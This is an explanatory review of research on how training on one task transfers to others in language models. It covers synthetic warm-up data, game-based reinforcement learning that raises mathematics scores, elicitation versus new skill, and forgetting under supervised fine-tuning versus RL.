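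In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained language models with 135 and 360 million parameters on a task that imitates a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack holds A and C. This task made up about 1 per cent of the models' training tokens. After language training and fine-tuning, the smaller model gained 3.9 points on questions that require several dependent steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Scores on questions that only compare separate facts did not consistently improve, and neither did perplexity.

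Warming up on queues, where the first item added is the first removed, gave worse results than no warm-up, even though queues, like stacks, require a model to remember earlier items. The stack task helped most at the start of language training and less in the middle, and it gave no average benefit afterwards. When it came at the start, its advantage was still present at every checkpoint tested, over 2.7 billion tokens of text.

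Veitsman and colleagues trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on other kinds of sequences before language. Starting with music or artificial grammars cut the tokens needed to reach the usual loss by about 40 per cent, while starting with protein sequences helped little more than starting with random numbers. The hidden structure of proteins shows mainly across related proteins, so a single sequence may give a model little practice at using what came before. Even music and artificial grammars did not reliably improve scores on language tests.

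### Knowledge, an operation or a better starting point

The warm-up data contain no knowledge in the ordinary sense, so something else must transfer. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that, in models below 25 million parameters, even training on sequences generated by a randomly initialised model transfers to natural data.

The warm-up leaves the weights at a better size for further training, which explains some of its benefit but not most of it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and performance dropped dramatically. In a similar test by Shinnick and colleagues, shuffled weights kept a small part of the benefit. The small gain that Veitsman and colleagues observed from random numbers may also be due to better-sized weights.

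The best evidence for a reusable operation comes from Fittschen and colleagues. They studied an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs", the circuit predicts "Dalloway". They put this circuit from a model warmed up on text into a model with random weights. After 30 million words of language training, the circuit alone gave about 80 per cent of the warm-up's full benefit. A hand-built version with no information about any language gave all of it. Replacing the circuit with random weights in the warmed-up model removed nearly all the benefit.

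That experiment used a text warm-up, but training on synthetic data seems to produce similar attention heads. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads of roughly this kind in models trained on automata as in untrained ones. Resetting the attention layers also reduced transfer the most. Jiang and colleagues also found the attention layers more useful for pure code, but for ordinary language they found the layers that process each position separately more useful. Retrieval by attention is therefore probably not the only operation that transfers.

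Learning an operation first can also give a model a better starting point for later learning. Models trained only on text eventually form induction circuits too, and in the experiment by Fittschen and colleagues, the warm-up's advantage faded as those circuits formed. If the circuit were all that mattered, a warm-up would only shorten early training. But the gains at 100 billion tokens, and the stack task's failure to help when it comes after language, suggest that early training also influences what a model learns later. None of these studies repeated the circuit transplant after such long training, so the cause of the lasting gains is still unknown.

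## Games and puzzles that raise mathematics scores

A warm-up on brackets or automata comes before a model has learned any language. Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to teach pre-trained models to play Snake or poker, and found that the models then score higher on mathematics tests.

Several groups have measured higher mathematics scores in models after training them on games and puzzles. But these models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so they may have learned something new about reasoning from the games, or they may only have begun to use what they had already learned.

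### How a model learns from Snake

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, on games. One was a version of Snake with two snakes on a 10-by-10 board. Nobody had to label the data by hand, because a program can compute which moves are good.

1. A small game-playing network plays many games, which supply 36,000 positions.
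2. The model receives a picture of the board and a text with the coordinates of the snakes and apples, the rules, and some advice on how to think.
3. It writes out its reasoning, then names the best next move and the moves that would kill its snake.
4. A program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format.
5. The model answers the same position several times. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the others.
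6. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

In an invented example, the snake's head is at (4, 4), its body at (3, 4), the other snake at (4, 5) and the only apple at (6, 4). Moving left or up is fatal. Moving right is best because it leaves the snake one step from the apple, while moving down leaves it three steps away. Four attempts might score as follows.

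| Attempt | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right moves, right format | 1.1 | 0.07 | +1.03 |
| Wrong moves, right format | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Wrong moves, right format | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Wrong moves, wrong format | 0 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

The reasoning that led to the first answer becomes more likely along with the answer, although the program never checked the reasoning. If counting squares carefully tends to produce correct moves, the model will count carefully more often, perhaps in geometry problems too.

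### Mathematics scores before and after

In the second game, Rotation, the model sees two pictures of a three-dimensional object and must decide whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three groups of tests that all include images. Other researchers made MM-Eureka by training the same Qwen model on mathematics questions.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Scenes of 3D blocks |
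|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 |
| Both games | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics (MM-Eureka) | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 |

Playing both games raised the mathematics score by 2.9 points, half a point more than training on mathematics did. The game-trained model's much larger lead in geometry is misleading. MM-Eureka, the model trained on mathematics, scored 3.8 per cent on one of the two geometry tests, compared with 45.6 for the original model, more likely because the grader could not read the format of its answers than because it had lost geometry skill. On the other test, MM-Eureka outscored the game-trained model by 53.1 to 51.0.

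Each game helped most with the mathematics it resembles. On a test called MathVerse, the Snake model was better at questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and the Rotation model was better at questions about angles and lengths.

The advice in the prompts may explain part of the gain in mathematics scores. The Snake prompt includes an instruction to calculate Manhattan distances (horizontal plus vertical steps), and the Rotation prompts suggest using rotation matrices, polar coordinates and comparisons of triangles. According to the paper's abstract, the model saw no equations during training, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion to use rotation matrices. When Xie and colleagues removed the advice from Snake, the mathematics score was 48.0, only 0.3 points above the original model's. Removing it from Rotation lowered the score less, from 49.3 to 48.9.

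### Self-play and the number of games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on text games without preparing any positions. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side −1. Some seats have an advantage, such as the first player's in tic-tac-toe, so the method subtracts from each reward a running average for that game and seat. The opponent improves whenever the model does, which keeps the games challenging.

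Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7, more than half of the full gain. Gains also varied widely with the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0.

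Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, suspected that rewards for winning also reinforce rules of thumb that work in only one game, such as "King beats Queen". They had GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and give it two marks. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. They then changed the advantage to

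A = A_game × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8. If the model won with a poker rule of thumb (φ = 0.1, ψ = 0), the win counts for 0.08. If it listed the possible cases and built on its earlier conclusions (φ = 0.9, ψ = 1), the win counts for 0.92.

Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL for comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Base | SPIRAL, rerun | STRATAGEM |
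|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

The AIME 2024 test combines that year's two 15-question exams, so the doubled score means three more correct answers. The gain on MATH-500 is more reliable, but it does not come from the games alone. GPT-4 had instructions to look for reasoning useful in mathematics and coding, and to give high marks for phrases such as "expected value" and "by Bayes' theorem".

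Using several games made little difference here too. Training on tic-tac-toe alone gave 76.4 per cent on MATH-500 and Kuhn poker alone gave 76.6 per cent, both slightly more than training on all three games together. Training on all three did better on AIME 2024, but by only two questions.

*Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed Game-RL, provides somewhat better evidence that variety helps. It used the code of 30 games to generate questions with checked answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 5,000 questions from 4, 10 or 20 games did better on unfamiliar tasks as the number of games rose. With 20 games, it gained 1.8 points on games it had not seen and 1.2 on general tests with images. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2.33 points across seven general image tests.

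### Ability the model already had

The main rival explanation is that the games teach little or no reasoning. A pre-trained model has learned to continue many kinds of text, so it may follow a mathematics question with a careful solution, a hasty guess or another question. Its score can be far below its ability, much as Karvonen's chess model played badly after a random opening. Any training that makes careful solutions more common will raise the score, whether the material is mathematics or Snake, an effect researchers call elicitation.

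A narrower version of the explanation is that models may learn the answer format. Grading programs look for the final answer in a particular place, often inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and give no credit for a correct answer written elsewhere. In both the games and the mathematics tests, Feng and colleagues told their model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so it practised the test format throughout its games. *MARO* (2026), which trained models on simulated social interaction, reports gains of about 2.5 to 3.3 points in both mathematics and instruction-following, but smaller gains on tests of knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had mainly learned to answer as instructed.

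Some of the best evidence that training can elicit existing abilities comes from a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, which found that some base models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong. Such rewards do not identify the correct answers, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do.

Xie and colleagues also trained a model on Snake with random moves as the correct answers. Its mathematics score stayed about the same (47.5, compared with 47.7 before training), and so did its score on block scenes. The gains from Snake therefore depended on correct rewards, and practice at writing long answers was not enough. But correct rewards may still have worked by reinforcing careful reasoning that the model was already capable of. Another experiment suggests this, because accuracy on the block scenes still rose from 54.9 to 80.1 per cent when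 the Snake board was described only in words. A model cannot learn to recognise blocks from text, so it must already have been able to recognise them well enough.

Training on ordinary conversation, with no game involved, can also raise mathematics scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy received mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another received ordinary chat prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies without reference answers.

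| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME, three years | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 41.3 | 14.3 | 82.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 43.6 | 11.7 | 82.3 |

Training on only 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 76.4 on MATH-500. The full chat training added 7.6 points, while training on three games added 4.8 in SPIRAL's own tests of the same base model. The chat result is not pure elicitation either, because a reward model may prefer correct reasoning, as Yin and colleagues point out. Still, because chat training also raises scores, comparing a game-trained model with an untrained one reveals little about the effect of games. Studies of chess lessons have the same problem when their control groups do no alternative activity.

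### How much is formatting

The size of the formatting effect varies widely between studies. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13 per cent to 55 after it learned to imitate examples, and to 65 after reinforcement learning. They attribute the low starting score largely to the model not following the answer template, so much of the gain may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics.

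GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, is a cleaner test because the original model already formatted its answers correctly there. The model scored 83 per cent before training, 82 after imitation and 88 after reinforcement learning. That 5-point gain compares with 52 points where formatting was a problem. Even the 5 points are not far transfer, because the counterexamples used in training are also mathematics.

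Published scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 also differ because each group tests the model differently. Before any further training, it scored 65.8 in tests by Feng and colleagues, 71.6 in tests by Yin and colleagues and 73.4 in the SPIRAL paper. After Feng and colleagues trained it with SPIRAL's method, it scored 71.0, which is lower than the SPIRAL paper's score for the base model. A gain of 5 or 10 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the test setup suited the model before that training.

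However, better formatting accounts for only about one point of the 7.6-point gain that chat training produced on MATH-500. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors into wrong reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. Chat training reduced formatting errors from 1.8 to 0.8 per cent and reasoning errors from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent. The improvement in reasoning could be either a new skill or more frequent use of an old one.

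### Separating new skill from elicited skill

Researchers try to tell these apart by letting a model attempt each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5 to 50 per cent. Before training, the model already had an 81 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If it had lacked the skill entirely, extra attempts would not have helped. A higher pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) at large k is therefore better evidence of a new skill than a higher score on one attempt.

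The results so far conflict. On MathVista, a test with images, Xie and colleagues found that the original model overtook both the game-trained and the mathematics-trained models when all had enough attempts. This favours elicitation, though many MathVista questions are multiple choice, and repeated guessing eventually gets those right. Yin and colleagues used 90 AIME problems, which are much harder to guess, and found that the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 32.

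An experiment to determine whether games teach a model new mathematical skills or only elicit ability it already has would need several controls. Researchers would train one copy of the model on games and three others for equally long: one on the same games with random rewards, one on chat, and one with rewards for answer format alone. They would show every copy, including an untrained one, examples of the required format and accept correct answers in any form. Each copy would then get hundreds or thousands of attempts at hard problems whose answers are difficult to guess. If games only elicit ability, the untrained copy should eventually solve nearly everything the game-trained copy solves. If they teach a new skill, the game-trained copy should solve some problems that no other copy can, and solve them again in a second run.

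Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) came closest in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo family only on four kinds of logic puzzle, first to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model, and then by reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model much less likely to try out a hypothesis or abandon a failed approach, so one version added a bonus for correct solutions to which the model would previously have assigned a low probability. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

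| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, 1 attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 16 | 34.0 |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23 | 73.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29 | 75.4 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36 | 76.7 |

The rise from 16 to 36 per cent on OlymMATH-Hard is impressive for a model that was given no mathematics during this training. But on the 16 problems that the model solved with the bonus and not with ordinary reinforcement learning, only 24 of its 512 attempts succeeded. At least half of those problems were therefore solved exactly once in 32 attempts, and the model could easily fail to solve them in another run. The reasoning patterns that the bonus was meant to preserve appeared in only three of the 24 successful attempts.

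The imitation stage also makes it hard to attribute the gains to the puzzles. The model copied long solutions from a stronger reasoner, and afterwards its solutions to mathematics problems were much longer and included more checking. This stage produced most of the gain on AIME, where reinforcement learning added only two to four points. Maniparambil and colleagues started with a model that already knew mathematics. They interpret the gains as better searching and checking with that knowledge, and do not claim that the puzzles taught the model any mathematics.

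## Mathematics training that leaves other skills unchanged or worse

Training on games can raise mathematics scores, but training on mathematics improves other skills much less reliably. In 2025 and 2026 several groups trained language models only on mathematics problems, then tested them on programming, science, conversation and following instructions. Some scores rose, many hardly moved and a few fell almost to zero. The results depended heavily on the training method and, when a model trained on several subjects, on their order.

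### How learning one task damages another

All of a network's skills depend on the same weights, so a change that improves mathematics can make other skills worse. Models tend to lose existing abilities when they train on a new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the 1980s.

A toy network with two weights, w and v, shows how this happens. Both weights start at 0, and the network's errors on two tasks are:

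chat error = w²

mathematics error = (w + v − 1)²

The network is already perfect at chat. Training it only on mathematics changes both weights equally until each is 0.5, which reduces the mathematics error to zero but raises the chat error to 0.25. Weights of w = 0 and v = 1 would make the network perfect at both tasks, but nothing in the mathematics training favours that solution.

Researchers often look for such conflicts by comparing the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient shows how its error changes when each weight is increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if training on each task would move the weights in the same direction, −1 if the directions are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. In the toy network, the chat gradient is zero at the start, so this comparison can't show a conflict until the chat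 error has begun to rise.

Two training subjects can also conflict in parts of a network even when a measurement of the whole network shows little conflict. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on several subjects. Across the whole network, the gradients for mathematics and general question answering had a cosine close to zero, which indicates little overall conflict. But the model's mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 when it trained on question answering after mathematics. Individual parts of the network did show consistent conflict.

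Training on the two subjects mostly changed different neurons, but many of the same neurons were active for both. Ding and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both groups by the number in at least one. The overlap was below 0.19 for the neurons that training on each subject changed most, and 0.515 for the neurons most active in each. Training on one subject can therefore damage performance in another by altering neurons that both rely on.

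### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They sorted their benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation). For each group they averaged the relative gains over the model's starting point:

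gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

The Transferability Index compares the gain in another group with the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × gain in the other group / gain in mathematics

If a model improves by 50 per cent in mathematics and 10 per cent in other reasoning, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the other skills got worse.

In most models that improved at mathematics, the improvement did not transfer to other subjects. Models trained with RL had consistently higher transferability indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The supervised fine-tuned models often had negative indices on non-reasoning tasks. But the models also differed in size, training data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment.

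### The same problems taught in two ways

The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. For RL, the 14B model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

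| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
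| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning and RL taught mathematics about equally well, but supervised fine-tuning lowered all four non-reasoning scores while RL raised them. The published indices for non-reasoning tasks are −41.2 for supervised fine-tuning and +29.3 for RL.

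The size of the index is less informative than its sign. Another fine-tuned version, trained on solutions without a long thinking stage, had an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, mainly because the formula divides by the improvement in mathematics, which was tiny. A low starting score also inflates the index. ACPBench accounts for most of the RL model's published index of 79.6 for other reasoning. Without it, the scores in the table give about 15 for RL and about zero for supervised fine-tuning. Without CoQA, the RL model's index for non-reasoning tasks would be about 5. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RL avoids damaging other skills than that mathematics training improves them.

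*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) measured reasoning skills separately and found a similar pattern. After training on mathematics alone, RL models lost less than fine-tuned ones on non-reasoning tasks, but their gains outside mathematics were limited.

### Distance from the starting model

To find out why the methods differed, Huan and colleagues measured how far each one moved the model's internal activations. They used principal component analysis, which summarises the activations by the few directions in which they vary most, and compared the average position before and after training. On mathematics questions, the RL model moved 8.5 units and the fine-tuned model moved 19.2. But on non-reasoning tasks the two models moved nearly the same distance (36.9 and 38.2), so these distances cannot explain why only the fine-tuned model got much worse at those tasks.

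When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model produced 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long mathematical solution. The RL model produced 14 such tokens. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to treat non-mathematical requests as mathematics problems.

Shenfeld and colleagues developed a more general account in *RL's Razor*, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

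KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

In one of their experiments, a small image network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any odd digit for an odd one and any even digit for an even one. Many different patterns of answers would be fully correct. The invented example below shows two ways the network can reach 99 per cent accuracy when the image shows an even digit.

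| Answer | Before training | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| 8 | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| An odd digit | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the starting model | – | 0.14 | 2.33 |

RL tends to find something like solution A, because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever solution the training examples contain, even if that solution is like B.

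The researchers had also trained their network to recognise clothing, and tested how much of that skill it kept. KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. The researchers then calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the use of rewards.

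*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. However, it also reports that supervised fine-tuning causes less forgetting when the solutions come from an RL-trained model. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* likewise attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, whether the method is RL or supervised.

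### Two challenges to the simple contrast

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using Huan and colleagues' data with the same Qwen model and with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They got results less favourable to RL.

| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: supervised | Qwen: RL | Gemma: before | Gemma: supervised | Gemma: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
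| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Science questions | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

RL on mathematics made Qwen worse at using tools and following instructions, but it made Gemma better at using tools and slightly worse at science. The effect on other skills therefore depends on the starting model as well as the method.

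The fine-tuned models with zeros in the table may often have run out of space before they answered, because Cheng and colleagues allowed at most 4,096 tokens for the science and tool-use answers, compared with 32,768 for GPQA. The zeros cannot mean that the models had forgotten their science, because the Qwen version improved on GPQA, which is also a science test. This is a real failure for anyone using the model, but it reflects a change in behaviour more than a loss of knowledge. Test conditions also affect the starting scores. The same Qwen model scored 54.3 on ACPBench before training in this study, compared with 10.7 in the original study, so most of the large gain in the original study must have come from how the researchers ran the test.

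Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies that training favours. In one programming task, Qwen used three approaches across 16 attempts before RL and one afterwards. The average number of approaches across 240 questions fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs one of these strategies, and worsens if it needs one that training has suppressed.

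Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that supervised fine-tuning has also been underestimated. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 checked solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, some skills outside mathematics had got worse, as in the earlier work. After eight passes, most had risen above their starting level. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent and the IFEval score from 64.2 to 68.9. Cheng and colleagues had stopped training after one and a half passes.

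The recovery depended on good data and a capable model. Training on lower-quality solutions left Qwen's LiveCodeBench score at 20.4, and a weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, was still worse at following instructions when training ended. Even the models that recovered became more likely to answer harmful requests.

### Five ways of teaching mathematics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five kinds of training. The table shows how many general reasoning tests had improved scores and gives the scores on one of them, LogiQA, a test of logical reading.

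| Training | Model | General tests improved | LogiQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 | 26.3 → 27.3 |
| More pre-training, on mathematical text | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 | 37.0 → 37.2 |
| Fine-tuning on science and mathematics questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 | 37.0 → 33.8 |
| Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions | Math-CoT | 2 of 8 | 37.0 → 34.9 |
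| Fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 | 65.4 → 73.1 |
| RL on mathematics problems | SimpleRL-Zero | 4 of 4 | 26.6 → 35.3 |

Models trained on long solutions or with RL did best, but the rows are not directly comparable. LIMO started from a 32-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well, while several of the others started from a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model. RL also helped another starting model less. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 11.6 points on GPQA but changed by one point or less on LogiQA, programming and school science.

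One comparison isolates the effect of solution length. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to shorten the answers in the training data for s1.1, a model similar to LIMO, to about 419 tokens. The model scored 73.9 on LogiQA when trained on the long answers but 59.6 when trained on the short ones, below the original model's 65.4. Training LIMO on only 817 mathematics problems also made its answers to LogiQA questions more than five times as long as before. The habit of working at length and checking probably carried over, and the model could apply it to any subject. This resembles the elicitation explanation for gains from games.

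### Mathematics-only RL on a small model

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on mathematics, general chat and following instructions, with 8,000 prompts for each. The table gives the average score in each area.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
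| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 8.2 points but lowered the scores for the other two skills, chat by 0.9 points and instruction following by 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as interference between domains, but losses this small are hard to distinguish from no change. They sampled four answers to every question, and the original model's chat average had a standard deviation of 1.16 points. Published deviations for instruction tests on a similar model are also about one point. The mathematics average had a standard deviation of only 0.48, so the 8.2-point gain is certainly real, and the 1.9-point loss in mathematics after chat training probably is too. They also used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

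The mathematics-only row is best read as showing no transfer, and possibly a slight loss. Establishing negative transfer would require consistent declines across several training runs. The trained model is better at mathematics and almost as good as before at everything else that was tested.

When Ding and colleagues trained a model with RL on mathematics alone, its programming score rose from 29.6 to 34.7, its question-answering score barely changed (60.6 to 60.8), and its creative writing score fell from 82.4 to 81.4. They too did only one run of each kind, so the change in writing may be noise.

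### Direction and order

Transfer from one subject to another is a poor predictor of transfer in the opposite direction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*When Domains Interact*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. In the logic problems, the model works out who is lying and who is telling the truth. The puzzles cover 36 types of task. The table shows the change in accuracy between the first and last training steps, in percentage points.

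| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic only a little and puzzles even less. Yang and colleagues suggest that pre-training had included a lot of mathematics and few puzzles, so almost any RL could bring out mathematical ability, while the models still had to learn how to solve the puzzles.

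Even the modest gain in science after mathematics training may not be a gain in scientific reasoning. The model's GPQA score rose from 10.7 to 19.6 per cent, but guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent. Since both scores are below chance, the model had probably just become better at giving answers in a form the grader could parse.

When a model trains on two subjects in turn, the order can matter more than the choice of subjects. Training on science alone brought the GPQA score to 38.3 per cent. Adding mathematics afterwards lowered it to 25.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, while training on mathematics first raised it to 40.8 per cent. The mathematics score was also lower when science came first, at 77.8 per cent compared with 82.8 per cent after training on mathematics alone.

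Forgetting does not explain every such loss. When the model was trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, it scored 63.8 per cent on logic, compared with 88.1 per cent after training on logic alone. Logic came last, so no later training could have erased it. The earlier subjects must have made the model worse at learning logic.

### When a loss keeps a specialist narrow

A general model whose other skills stay the same or drop by one point after mathematics training is still a general model, because it keeps the broad abilities it had from pre-training. Only the larger losses, which a user would notice, come close to making it a specialist: the fall from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning, and the 12.9-point drop in science caused by later mathematics training.

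Lower scores on other skills after mathematics training are weak evidence that the model lacks those skills. A score near zero can come from answers that are too long or in the wrong format, and some losses disappear with more of the same training. A loss is stronger evidence only if it remains when the test accepts any readable answer and allows enough space, and if a little retraining does not reverse it. None of these studies shows a loss that meets both conditions.

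Ding and colleagues trained a model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and its mathematics score had fallen from 66.5 to 57.7 by the end. They then briefly retrained it on mathematics problems, which restored the score to 66.0 and changed the other three scores by less than 0.6 points. Most of the mathematical skill must have survived, because the model recovered it so quickly.

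Without further training, the researchers recovered 57 per cent of the mathematics performance lost to question-answering training. They reset about a tenth of the network's weights towards their earlier values, choosing those that both tasks used and that question-answering training had pushed in a harmful direction. This lowered question-answering performance by 0.13 points. In a smaller version of the test, resetting randomly chosen weights recovered nothing.

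### Preventing the damage

Mixing the subjects from the start is the simplest precaution. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, science and logic, mixed training averaged 71.9 per cent, compared with 70.0 for the best sequence of subjects and 56.3 for the worst. However, mathematics scored lower with mixed training (80.4 per cent) than in the best sequence (84.0).

If a model has to be trained on subjects one after another, a developer can replay some of the old material alongside the new. In the toy network, adding chat examples to the mathematics training would move w back towards 0, and the network would rely on v instead. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the mix during training to give more weight to skills that are behind or unstable. In Qwen models that accept images, the method preserved general abilities and also improved reasoning.

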